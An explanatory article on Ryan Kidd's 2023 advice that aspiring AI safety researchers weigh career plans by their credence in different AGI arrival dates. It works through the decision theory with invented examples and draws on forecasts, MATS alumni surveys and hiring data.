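# The advice that aspiring AI safety researchers should roughly argmax over AGI timelines

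## The 2023 post and its four-step exercise

Roughly argmaxing over AGI timelines is a method for choosing a career plan in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could cause catastrophes and how to prevent them. People who use it weigh each plan by how much good it would do and how likely AI is to develop on the schedule the plan assumes. Ryan Kidd proposed the method in *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, a short post published on 3 March 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum whose users have long discussed AI risk. He wrote it for newcomers, who have to decide whether to start work at once with the skills they have or train for some years first, without knowing how soon advanced AI will arrive.

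Kidd was then co-director of the training programme MATS and is now its chief executive. He had entered the field not long before. In a 2024 talk to the AI Alignment Network in Japan, he recalled finishing a physics PhD, finding hardly any route into the field, and joining MATS as one of five scholars in its pilot round. MATS fellows do research for 12 weeks under a mentor in Berkeley or London, with a stipend and the chance of a funded extension. Since late 2021, 631 people have taken part, and 75% of alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*.

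### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Kidd does not define it in the post, which matters because the expected date depends on the definition. In March 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus had separate questions open about a weak form of AGI and a stronger one. Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, reported forecasts of a little over two years for the weak form and about ten for the stronger one. In his 2024 talk, Kidd used the stronger definition, which requires a system to withstand two hours of conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine (an "adversarial Turing test"), assemble a model car, and do well on tests of knowledge and coding. Two people who expect the same future could therefore fill in the exercise differently. One commenter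 under the post gave a median forecast of about 15 years until "AGI-that-can-kill-us", whose arrival is arguably the date that matters for this purpose.

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, though LessWrong's *AI Timelines* page also uses the term for forecasts of lesser milestones. A useful timeline gives probabilities for a range of dates rather than a single year. People with "short timelines" put most of their probability on the next few years. A person's credence in a claim is the probability they give it.

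P(doom) is informal shorthand for the probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Kidd showed his Japanese audience published estimates from well-known researchers and executives that ranged from 10% to more than 99%.

Marginal impact is the difference that one person's work makes, given what everyone else is doing. Kidd measures it as a reduction in P(doom). If the probability of catastrophe would be 20% without a certain researcher and 19.999% with her, her marginal impact is a thousandth of a percentage point. If someone equally good would have done the same work in her place, her marginal impact is close to zero. Marginal impact is also different from personal credit. A commenter pointed out that the plan with the highest marginal impact might be to join or build a team, or to explain why a piece of research failed so that a hundred other groups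 can avoid the mistake.

In mathematics, the maximum of a function is the highest value it reaches, and the argmax is the input that produces that value. If three plans score 2, 5 and 3, the maximum is 5 and the argmax is the second plan. The tilde in Kidd's title means "approximately".

### The problem Kidd saw

Kidd had noticed people entering the field who came to believe that AGI was near and P(doom) was high, then dropped everything else to work on research agendas that might produce results within a few years. He thought many of them lacked the "toolbox" or research experience to contribute much in that time. He gives no figures for how common this was, but as co-director of a programme for such people, he was well placed to see it.

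The newcomers reasoned that because AGI will probably come soon, they should do work that produces results soon. This doesn't follow unless they also consider how much they could each add to that work. Someone with no research experience may contribute almost nothing to a project that has to finish in four years, but a good deal to one that begins after a doctorate. Kidd more or less shared the belief in short timelines, but this missing step bothered him. In a forum comment from around the same period, he described the timelines of MATS's management as already "fairly short".

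The question had come up on LessWrong before. In 2021 Tom Lieberum asked how his timelines should influence his career choice, and in 2022 John Wentworth argued that timelines are mostly not strategically relevant to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Kidd added a procedure, which he says he sometimes gave people instead of telling them what to work on, so that the answer would come from their own estimates.

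### The four steps

In the first step, the newcomer writes down their credence that AGI will arrive in each of 2027, 2032 and 2042. Kidd does not say whether the three numbers should add up to 100%. Taken literally, they could not, since AGI might also arrive in 2029, in 2055 or never, so each date is best read as standing for the years around it. The total doesn't affect which plan scores highest, because only the ratios between the credences matter.

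Next, the newcomer writes a plan for each date as if that date were certain. A mathematics graduate who knew AGI would arrive in 2027 might look for a job assisting an existing research team. If she knew it would arrive in 2032, she might spend two or three years as a software engineer at a technology startup and then move into AI safety. For 2042, she might do a PhD. Pretending to be certain keeps the plans distinct, whereas someone planning for all three dates at once could end up with a vague compromise. But a commenter pointed out that a person who is certain of the date has no reason to plan ways of learning more about it.

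The third step is to estimate the marginal impact of each plan. This seems to mean each plan's impact in the world it was written for, so the PhD plan would be judged assuming AGI arrives in 2042. Kidd notes that impact may depend on how AGI comes about as well as on the researcher's skill. His example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside an AI model by studying its internal parts. Even the best interpretability researcher might achieve less if AGI arrived in 2023 than if it arrived some years later, after the methods had had time to scale to larger models.

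In the last step the newcomer multiplies each plan's impact by the credence in its date and works towards the plan with the highest product. In symbols, if p(y) is the credence in year y and m(y) is the impact of the plan for that year, the choice is

argmax over y of p(y) × m(y), with y = 2027, 2032 or 2042.

The exercise multiplies the probability of each AGI date, p(y), by the good that a researcher's plan for that date would do. By this rule, a student who thinks 2032 twice as likely as 2042 should still prepare for 2042 if her plan for that year would do three times as much good. A hurried reader could take the title to mean that researchers should plan for the most probable date, which is the argmax of p(y) alone. That is close to the habit Kidd was trying to correct. The two rules agree when all three plans would do equal good, but Kidd doubts that this is true for people without experience.

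The weighting can favour an improbable early date as easily as a later one. Kidd applied this reasoning to MATS in a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He took 2033 as the median date to prepare for and put the chance of AGI by 2028 at about 20%. Yet he wanted to "front load your concern" towards the earlier scenarios, because an early arrival leaves less time for research and policy and so may be more dangerous.

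### Kidd's own qualifications

Kidd hedges the rule with a tilde because he expects people to blend elements of their three plans. He writes that those who are risk averse about their impact should perhaps avoid a true argmax and pick a plan that does some good in all three scenarios. Some may want to require a minimum level of usefulness if AGI arrives in 2027. Some short-timeline projects also prepare people better than others for long-timeline research, which is a reason to prefer them.

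Sometimes the plans share their first steps, which makes the decision easy for now. Kidd suspects that this is uncommon among people with no research experience. He argues that a PhD in a top lab makes most people much better at some aspects of research, while a job in emerging technology makes most people much better at software engineering and operations. Both are poor plans for someone who expects AGI in four years.

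He also warns against adjusting credences to justify a plan one already likes. The warning applies at least as strongly to the impact estimates in the third step. A newcomer can compare her timeline with published forecasts, but she has no published forecasts of how useful she will be in 2032, so little stops her from choosing an estimate that favors the plan she prefers.

Kidd tells readers to revisit the plan often and expect it to change, though not in a direction they could have predicted. Anyone who can already tell which way their credence will move should move it now. He also asks readers to imagine the whole field following the same advice and consider whether the field would then make a predictable mistake.

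The post is about a page long. Kidd opens with an "epistemic status", LessWrong's term for a note on how far to trust what follows. He says that the model rests mostly on a few hours of dedicated thought, that he wrote the post in 30 minutes, and that he thinks the idea is "probably worth considering". The haste shows in places, as the post has no worked example or sample numbers, and Kidd never explains how a newcomer to a field could estimate their effect on the probability of a global catastrophe. The post drew eight comments, most of them friendly to the approach.

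### Why 2027, 2032 and 2042

The strongest objection to the exercise in those comments was to its dates. One commenter, who put most of the probability on the next five years, feared that the exercise would mislead people into "not being at all helpful" and asked why it didn't use 2024, 2026 and 2028 instead. Kidd replied that his three dates were particularly significant in his own timelines and made a good default spread "based on community opinion", but that others could choose different years. Anyone trying the exercise today will need to do so, because 2027 is now a month away.

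Forecasts from the months around the post mostly support him. Six weeks earlier, eight members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) had on average given AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2026, 31% by 2030 and 50% by 2041. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists a Metaculus median of 2040 for the stronger form of AGI in October 2022. By late March 2023 that median had moved to about 2033. So 2032 and 2042 are near the middle of what these forecasters expected, and 2027 represents an early arrival that they thought unlikely but far from negligible. The commenter's dates would have left out most of the futures that Samotsvety considered plausible.

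But the three dates skew early. Samotsvety's average forecast gave a 37% chance that AGI would arrive after 2050 or never, which none of the dates covers. The "community" in Kidd's reply also consisted of people who already took AGI seriously. In the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risks, superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events) gave about a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and a 21% chance that he would by 2050. None of these forecasts deserves much deference. Samotsvety's members pointed out that they had built their own record mainly on political and technological questions due to be resolved within a year. Still, a newcomer in 2023 who found the superforecasters persuasive would have needed a fourth date, well after 2042, and a plan for it.

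## Calculating which plan to choose, and when to hedge

A newcomer has to combine her credences and impact estimates into one score for each plan. Kidd tells her to take each plan's marginal impact "weighted by your credence in the respective AGI timelines". This wording can be read in two ways, which can lead to different career choices.

Write p_j for her credence in scenario j, and I_ij for the impact of plan i if scenario j happens. If i is the plan for 2027 and j is 2042, I_ij is the good that her 2027 plan would do if AGI took until 2042 to arrive. The word "respective" favours the product given earlier, which in this notation is

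matched score of plan i = p_i × I_ii.

This leaves out whatever the plan would achieve if AGI arrived at another time. Standard decision theory includes it:

full expected impact of plan i = sum over j of p_j × I_ij.

Kidd may well have had the second formula in mind, since following his advice to the risk averse requires estimating how a plan made for one AGI date would turn out if AGI arrived at another. But his four steps don't include making those estimates.

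The formulas agree if every plan is useless outside its own scenario. Otherwise, they can disagree even about trivial decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has an example about a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Taking it is worth 5 to him in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't, an average of 4, so he should take it. The matched scores favor leaving it at home. The umbrella is his plan for rain and gets 0.6 × 5 = 3, while leaving it is his plan for dry weather and gets 0.4 × 10 = 4. The umbrella gets the lower score because its score omits its value on a dry day.

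### A worked example

Here are some invented numbers for three career plans, with the credence in each date in brackets.

| Plan | 2027 (0.5) | 2032 (0.3) | 2042 (0.2) | Matched score | Full expected impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: start work now | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| B: train for a few years | 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 1.8 | 3.25 |
| C: take a long PhD route | 0 | 1 | 12 | 2.4 | 2.7 |

The units of impact are arbitrary, since doubling every impact in the table would leave the plans in the same order. The newcomer only needs to know how the plans' impacts compare, not her effect on P(doom) in percentage points.

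Someone who plans for the most likely date will choose A, and someone who uses matched scores will choose C. Someone who uses full expected impact will choose B, which scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 6 = 3.25.

Planning for the most likely date is the easiest of these to reject. The philosopher Toby Ord shows why in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), using a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The forecast implies a 28% chance that AI will transform the world during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. The next term is the most likely, but a person who planned only for that term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

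Matched scores tend to overrate long training. They leave out 1.5 of A's 2.5 points and 1.45 of B's 3.25, but only 0.3 of C's 2.7. I didn't choose the numbers to produce this pattern, and something like it will probably appear in most realistic tables. A person who starts work now will still have done something useful if AGI comes late, whereas a person in the second year of a PhD when AGI arrives may have done almost nothing. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives a further reason: direct work aimed at an early arrival also builds a research community that can turn to other problems if there is more time. A reader who follows Kidd's steps literally could therefore overcorrect for the rush into short-term work, so it is worth filling in all nine cells.

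Even then, B's lead is fragile. If the credence in 2027 stays at 0.5 and the credence in 2042 is q, the credence in 2032 is 0.5 − q. B does equally well at both later dates, so it scores 3.25 whatever q is. C scores (0.5 − q) × 1 + q × 12 = 0.5 + 11q, which is higher than 3.25 once q passes 0.25. The table puts q at 0.2, and few people could credibly claim to know their credence in a date 16 years away to within five percentage points. A is further behind, and overtakes B only if the credence in 2027 rises above two thirds.

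C can still be worth choosing despite the zero in its row. Ord considers writing a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have a real effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so he reckons the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He might regret the choice if transformative AI came that soon, but a very good project can still be worth doing after losing a fifth of its value.

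### Splitting time and blending plans

Kidd's tilde allows for mixing plans, which can mean two things. One is dividing time between them. If impact is proportional to time spent, this cannot beat the best single plan. A newcomer who gives a share t of her time to A and the rest to B scores 2.5t + 3.25(1 − t), which is at most 3.25, the score for B alone.

*How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (Buchak, 2023) gets the same result for a donor with $200 to give and two charities to choose from. Each $100 does either one or two units of good, depending on whether the charity is effective. Giving $100 to each charity has an expected value halfway between those of giving all $200 to one or to the other. A donor who maximises expected value therefore has no reason to split the money unless the second $100 does less good than the first, or the charities affect each other's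 work.

Diminishing returns change the answer for careers too. If half of the newcomer's time were enough to get 70% of a plan's impact, splitting it evenly between A and B would score about 4.0, well above B alone. This might be true of someone with a few small projects that each have an easy first part. Training often works the other way, because half a PhD is worth much less than half of a whole one. If half the time brought only 30% of the impact, the same split would score 1.7, worse than any of the three plans.

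The other kind of mixing is to find one activity that is useful in several scenarios. Suppose a job on an existing team would do 1.5 units of good if AGI arrived in 2027, 5 in 2032 and 6 in 2042. Its full expected impact would be 3.45, higher than that of any plan in the table, even though it isn't the best option for any of the three dates. Choosing it doesn't require risk aversion. It does need its own row in the table, which the steps as written might not produce because they cover only plans that assume a single date.

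### Risk aversion and required minimums

Some people will want to hedge even when hedging lowers their expected impact. A common way to represent this is to take the square root of each impact before averaging, so that going from 0 to 1 counts for more than going from 11 to 12. In the example, A then scores 1.57, B 1.58 and C 0.99. A and B are practically tied, while C is far behind because most of its value comes from one unlikely success. With cube roots, which represent a slightly stronger aversion to risk, A leads B by 1.35 to 1.31.

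Buchak prefers to leave the impacts as they are and give less weight to the better outcomes. In one of her illustrations, an improvement with a probability of 0.4 gets a weight of 0.4 squared, or 0.16. Applied to the table, that rule gives A 2.25 units, which is its guaranteed 2 plus 0.25 for an even chance of one more. B gets 1.88 and C gets 0.69. So a moderately cautious person could defend either A or B, depending on how she represents her caution.

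Setting a required minimum is a cruder way to hedge. If the newcomer requires at least 1 unit of impact if AGI arrives in 2027, only A qualifies, and choosing it over B loses her 0.75 points, nearly a quarter of B's score. A minimum of 0.5 excludes only C, which she wasn't going to choose anyway. It makes sense to calculate this loss before adopting a minimum.

The usual reason for being risk averse about personal income, that a first home matters more than a second, doesn't apply to a researcher's choice of plan. Tomasik (2013) observes that people usually carry this attitude over into charity, where they want to make sure of having some impact and pay too little attention to how much. The people a researcher is trying to protect gain nothing from her certainty that she was the one who helped.

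If what matters is whether AI causes an existential catastrophe, there are only two outcomes, and the best plan is the one that makes catastrophe least likely. A researcher's overall P(doom) is the average of its values in the three scenarios, weighted by her credences. On Kidd's measure of impact, a plan therefore lowers her overall P(doom) by exactly the plan's expected impact, and B lowers it most. B is best however terrible she thinks the catastrophe would be. It is also best under Buchak's rule, provided she applies the rule to the fate of the world and not to her own contribution. If she chooses A because its impact is steadier, she accepts a higher chance of catastrophe in exchange for more confidence that she made a difference.

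In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that such preferences are not purely benevolent, without calling them wrong. In one of their examples, two people each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does a little harm, and a risky one, which saves four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects would succeed. If both people want to be sure of their own contribution, they choose the safe projects and save four lives but do some harm. The two risky projects together would also save four lives for certain, without the harm.

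If two researchers prepare for different AGI dates, one of them may turn out to have prepared for the wrong date, but together they can still do more good than if both had chosen a compromise. I think this is a strong argument against personal hedging for its own sake. There are still other reasons for caution, such as needing an income or knowing that one would give up after years without results.

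### Leaving diversification to the field

The argument depends on the two researchers preparing for different dates. If newcomers have similar credences and fill in similar tables, they may all choose B and still be in training if AGI arrives in 2027. *Risk aversion and investment for altruists* describes the same problem among donors. If donors hold similar investments, they will all lose money at once and the causes they support will run short, so a small donor can't ignore risk just because her money is a tiny part of the total.

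People who estimate marginal impact properly already account for the field's need to diversify. As more newcomers choose B, each additional one adds less, and the few who are ready to work in 2027 become more valuable. Some newcomers should then find that A scores higher for them, and by choosing it they would diversify the field without being risk averse about their own careers.

In practice, people can't see what everyone else has chosen. Gavin Leech and Jan Kulveit, in *We can do better than argmax*, say that picking the top option suits a single extra researcher but is a poor way to run a community. They propose that the community spread itself by a formula called softmax, in which the share of people on plan i is

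exp(s_i / T) divided by the sum of exp(s_k / T) over all plans k,

where s_i is the plan's score and T, the "temperature", is higher when people are less sure of the scores. At a temperature of 1, the full expected impacts in the table would send 49% of newcomers to B, 28% to C and 23% to A. At 0.25 the shares would be 86%, 10% and 4%. The formula is a helpful reminder that a community can agree on the best plan and still want people on the others. But someone has to choose the temperature, and the answer depends heavily on it. An estimate of how quickly each kind of work becomes crowded would be a better guide where one exists.

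Hedging for the field can also favour the opposite kind of plan from hedging for oneself. In the example, a cautious individual leans towards A, the plan for early AGI. But Ord thinks that people who already work on AI risk are hedging strongly against early AGI, and may even be betting on it, while governments and the rest of society prepare too little for it. If he is right, a newcomer who wants to balance the efforts of AI safety researchers should lean towards plans that take longer to produce results.

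### Working for a scenario one thinks unlikely

One commenter on Kidd's post raised a practical worry. Suppose a researcher would have 8 times as much impact if AGI came late, but thinks AGI is 7 times as likely to come early. The late plan has the higher expected impact, by 8 to 7, so she spends years working as if AGI were far off while believing that it probably isn't. The commenter expected this to cause "a lot of cognitive dissonance" and perhaps to backfire.

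In a case this close, I think the commenter is right to resist the late plan. Its lead is only 14%, much less than the likely error in the estimates, and it would disappear if the strain made her an eighth less productive on that plan. The 8 to 7 comparison also uses only matched scores. Suppose her early plan would do 1 unit of good in either scenario, while her late plan would do 8 units in a late scenario and none in an early one. Both plans would then have the same full expected impact, and the early plan would win if it were even slightly more useful in the late scenario.

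The objection weakens as the gap widens. If the late plan would have 80 times the impact at the same odds, it would be worth accepting some discomfort. She can also prepare for the possibility that AGI is far away without believing that it is, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. The greater danger may be that she escapes the discomfort by changing her forecast to suit her job, as Kidd warned. Leech and Kulveit describe people artificially lengthening their AI timelines to justify work that isn't at the top of the community's list. A researcher has less need to do this if she can admit that her work probably won't matter but is still her best option.

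## Estimating how much good each plan would do

The worked example used invented impacts, so a newcomer doing the exercise herself has to estimate her own, and Kidd gives her little help with this. The task is easier if she separately estimates how long each plan would take to make her useful, how many other people would be doing the same work by then, and how much that work would matter if AGI arrived on the date in question. There is some evidence on each of these, but not enough to fill in any cell of the table with confidence.

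### How much training is worth it

Suppose AGI is T years away and a newcomer can either start work now or train for k years first. If she achieves nothing useful while training, she gets T − k working years instead of T, so training does more good only if it makes her more than T / (T − k) times as productive. The table gives this break-even figure for a five-year PhD. The last column assumes that a year of PhD research is worth half as much as a year in a job.

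| Years until AGI | PhD research worth nothing | PhD research worth half |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

If AGI is six years away, a five-year PhD leaves a researcher one year to use it, so it would have to make her six times as productive to do as much good as starting work now. If AGI is 16 years away, the PhD needs to make her only about 1.5 times as productive. A single year of training needs to make her only 1.2 times as productive, even if AGI is six years away. Most people should therefore train for a while, and the harder choice is whether to train for one year or five.

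The calculation also depends on how much she could do today. Kidd worried that many newcomers could do almost nothing, in which case even long training would be worthwhile. One commenter on *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* thought people overestimate how many years they need, noting that a few had made useful contributions within their first year and that several respected senior researchers had only a few years' experience. The commenter conceded that the quick starters generally had backgrounds in machine learning or AI. This weakens the point considerably, because Kidd was writing about people without one.

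Another commenter tried a rule from optimal stopping theory. Someone who must choose among options that appear one at a time should look at roughly the first 37% without committing, then take the next one that is better than all of those. With 15 years until AGI, that means five or six years of exploring. But the commenter couldn't say when the exploring had begun. Counting an earlier job in software engineering left about three more years of exploring, and counting a computer science degree as well left less than one. The rule also assumes that rejected options never come back, which is rarely true of careers.

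The right amount of training depends on the job too. Gleave, in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, argues that newcomers undervalue PhDs as preparation for leading research, because the alternatives are usually much worse at teaching it. But he doesn't think a PhD is the best preparation for most roles, and he advises people who want to become strong empirical researchers to start as research engineers on a great team. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS fellows with research experience do "so much better on average" than those with less, and that staying in academia through a PhD is a strong option for many. This is some evidence for training, but people with a lot of research experience also tend to be people who liked research and were good at it.

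That makes it worth testing one's fit before committing five years. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* treats personal fit as especially important for this decision, and warns against starting a PhD before checking whether one can go straight into the work. One of Kidd's commenters likewise suggested an internship or a publication first, since a PhD can be lonely and unproductive. Other tests are quicker. Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor, asks applicants to spend about ten hours on a small interpretability project and present what they find. Anyone can set themselves a similar task over a weekend.

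The same commenter thought that people who choose research "drastically underestimate" what they could do on short timelines through governance or outreach. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, told Qureshi (2026) that people without a background in AI can get into operations, communications or policy roles in a couple of months.

Policy work probably takes less preparation than research mainly for people who already have relevant experience. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) describes generalist openings that seem to attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations, and government jobs that may require a certain citizenship or a law degree. Hiring managers told MATS that many technically strong candidates don't understand how government works, and that people can learn much of it only by working there. A former civil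 servant might be useful within months, while a mathematics graduate might need as long to prepare for policy as for research.

### What happened to MATS alumni

MATS has the most detailed figures on how newcomers fare. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and found that 78% of the 72 who replied were working on alignment, 49% in jobs or internships and 29% independently. Only 20% had a PhD, so people can enter the field without one.

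The survey is less informative about a newcomer's chances. Only 46% of alumni replied. If none of the others were working on alignment, the true share would be 36%, and if all of them were, it would be 90%. MATS has since reported that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, so the low end of that range looks unlikely. But MATS is selective, and the people it accepts might have done well without the programme. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and about 120 received offers (MATS, 2026).

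According to the same analysis, successful, engaged alumni were the most likely to answer a 2025 survey that received 123 responses, so its results are an upper bound on what the programme achieves. Newcomers would learn much more from a follow-up of applicants who narrowly missed a place.

Even a perfect employment figure would not measure marginal impact, because someone equally good might otherwise have taken the same job. One respondent to the 2024 survey had been applying for AI safety positions "for years now" and had begun to doubt that being hired would make much difference.

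### How crowded the field is

The commenter who thought people overestimate training time also suggested that being one researcher in a field of 300 is more useful than being one in a field of 1,500. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) assumes that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work on it, so each doubling of the work adds the same amount to the chance. One more unit of work then raises the chance in proportion to 1/x, where x is the total work. By this rule, joining 300 people is worth five times as much as joining 1,500.

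However, the total has to include all the work people will do before they need the solution, so the number of people in the field when one starts can mislead. If AGI arrives in 2042, a paper from 2023 is one contribution among nineteen years of research. Early work keeps its advantage if AGI comes soon or if later researchers build on it.

The commenter's figure of 300 was about right for technical researchers in 2022, when perhaps another 100 people worked on governance and other non-technical questions. A September 2025 count of AI safety organisations found about 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time-equivalent staff. If growth has continued at a similar rate, the total is now around 1,500. The count is rough. It listed 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, though someone there estimated 18, and 25 non-technical staff at a Cambridge centre, though someone there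 thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. Still, non-technical work seems to have grown much faster than technical work, so the case for choosing governance because it is neglected is weaker than it was in 2023.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, about twice the number of staff in the 2025 count. Many of the fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Yet employers say they can't find enough senior researchers. In 23 interviews in late 2025, hiring managers, research leads and funders told MATS that each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before quality suffers, so organisations look for people who need little supervision. Kidd believed that one manager on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 people reporting to them.

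An estimate of a newcomer's marginal impact should therefore subtract the value of the time she takes from others. If a senior researcher spends a day a week helping her, she needs to produce more than that day was worth, and in her first months she may not. This favours plans that end with her able to work independently or supervise other people, provided she can do so before AGI arrives. Research managers are among the hardest people to find, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that good ones don't have to be great researchers.

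A PhD is worth more for what it teaches than as a credential. The people MATS interviewed placed most weight on having worked with a candidate or on a reference from a researcher they trusted. They placed little on ordinary academic recommendations, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". A student whose supervisor is well known in AI safety can get both the training and the reference. Someone who writes a thesis far from the field may need more time after the PhD to earn the reference.

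### Whether work for early AGI counts for more

Cotton-Barratt wanted to know how to divide effort between AI that arrives within 20 years and AI that arrives in the 50 years after that. He gives two reasons to favour the early case. People can see more clearly what would help soon, and work aimed at a later date adds to a larger total. He combines them with the probabilities:

value of early work / value of later work = (p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S).

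Here S stands for soon and L for later, p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is all the work people will do before they need a solution. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22 for p_S/p_L, 1.5 for n_S/n_L and 10 for r_L/r_S, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work on the soon case is about three times as valuable as work on the later case, even though the soon case is less than a quarter as likely.

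Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption, that work today attracts more work later. If adding 1% to the work on a problem now means there will always be 1% more of it, the time available no longer affects the comparison. The value of work on the early case relative to the later one is then the ratio of their probabilities multiplied by how much more past work the later problem has had, or 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which puts the later case ahead by half. He expected the truth to lie between the two models and leaned weakly towards doing more for early AI.

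The inputs are too uncertain to support much more than that. In the first model, early work is worth about an eighth as much as later work if one uses everybody's lowest guesses, and about 150 times as much if one uses the highest. The figures are also dated. His early period runs to 2035, so it includes two of Kidd's three dates, and few people in the field would now call it the unlikely period for AGI.

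The argument resurfaced in 2026 in the comments on Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*. One commenter agreed with much of the essay but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. This was partly because the commenter gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years. The other reasons concerned leverage, meaning how much good a given effort does if AGI comes at a certain time. The commenter argued that it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present one, and that early AGI is more dangerous, which leaves more risk to remove. The commenter added that work for short timelines tends to remain useful if AGI comes late, more so than work for long timelines does if AGI comes early.

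Another reader doubted that last point, arguing that AI companies have used the belief that AGI is near to justify building it themselves, and that this does harm however long AGI takes.

Ord argues for slower work because it can grow so much. He and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now employs hundreds. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that AI transforms the world first. His examples are all successes, and most people who try to found a field or a movement achieve far less, but his argument doesn't require the typical project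 to succeed if the best ones do enough good.

Kidd's measure leaves out how good the future would be if humanity avoids an AI takeover. Forethought roughly estimates that such a future is worth 30% to 50% more if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than if this happens by 2027, mainly because an early, rapid transition makes it more likely that a handful of people will seize power. Someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore need to reduce it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought finds it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field well can achieve the larger reduction.

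Most newcomers probably can't do much by 2027. Leverage multiplies what a person is able to do, so even a large multiplier barely helps someone who can do almost nothing by then. The debate over leverage matters more to a newcomer when she compares later arrival dates for AGI, because she could have trained by those dates.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen would extend those dates. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he argues that people should work on what would save humanity if AGI comes in 20 or 50 years, as well as on what would help within the next ten. He sets a demanding standard for AGI and doesn't think it very likely to arrive very soon. Ord's discount for writing a book is larger for projects this slow, but it needn't rule them out. A 20-year project is worth six times as much to someone who gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving before it's finished as to someone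 who gives it 90%, yet either might dismiss the project by saying that AGI is coming too soon.

### Which skills keep their value

So far we have assumed that a trained person is equally useful in every year before AGI. This is doubtful if AI takes over the work she trained for. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed people to steer or contribute. The companies measured different things, but both relied heavily on people while AI did a good deal of the work.

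AI tools currently seem to make experience more valuable. The people MATS interviewed said that senior engineers get much more out of these tools than juniors do, because they notice when the code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it and have to rewrite it later. Organisations expect to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, and to place more weight on research taste, the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing and how to approach them.

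Forecasts of which kind of researcher will become most valuable are less consistent. In the 2024 version of its hiring study, MATS found that safety teams at the largest AI companies mainly wanted "iterators", who run experiments on an established research agenda, while organisations with 10 to 30 staff had a greater need for "amplifiers", who manage people and projects. By late 2025, most of the technical organisations it interviewed expected "connectors", who create new agendas, to become more valuable within two years. A little later, Kidd bet that amplifiers would be the most sought after. None of these predictions is reliable enough for a newcomer to base a five-year plan on.

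Todd advises starting with what is valuable now and then adjusting for what AI is likely to change. He points to radiologists, who spend only about a third of their time analysing images. AI has become good at that part, yet employment of radiologists has risen, because the job includes a lot that AI can't yet do. By the same reasoning, a PhD spent mostly running routine experiments could lose much of its value before it ends, while one spent choosing problems and finding mistakes should keep more of it.

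AI could also make slow research agendas more attractive. Kidd suggested that AI systems might compress decades of technical work into a much shorter period, so early progress on an agenda that looks too slow could give them something to build on. If so, a researcher's most useful years may be those just before AGI, when she can direct many AI systems at a problem she already understands. She would still need time to learn the problem, and the junior jobs where researchers have often done this learning may be among the first to disappear.

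## Changing the plan as forecasts and the field change

We have assumed so far that the newcomer chooses a plan once and keeps to it. In practice she can change course, and in two years she will know more about AI and about herself. Kidd tells readers to revisit their plans often, but in his four steps they score each plan as if they will never change it. This undervalues plans that are easy to leave and plans that teach her something.

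### Planning to switch

A commenter on *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* proposed comparing policies instead of fixed plans. A policy includes what to do if AGI hasn't come by a certain date. The commenter split the future into 2023–2027, 2027–2032 and 2032–2042. A newcomer could follow a strategy suited to the first period and reconsider if 2027 passed without AGI, or one suited to the first two and reconsider in 2032.

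In the worked example, suppose she starts work now and begins a few years of training if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027. If it has, she does 2 units of good, as in plan A. If AGI comes in 2032 she does 5, one less than in plan B because she trained later, and if it comes in 2042 she does 6. With credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the policy scores

0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 6 = 3.7.

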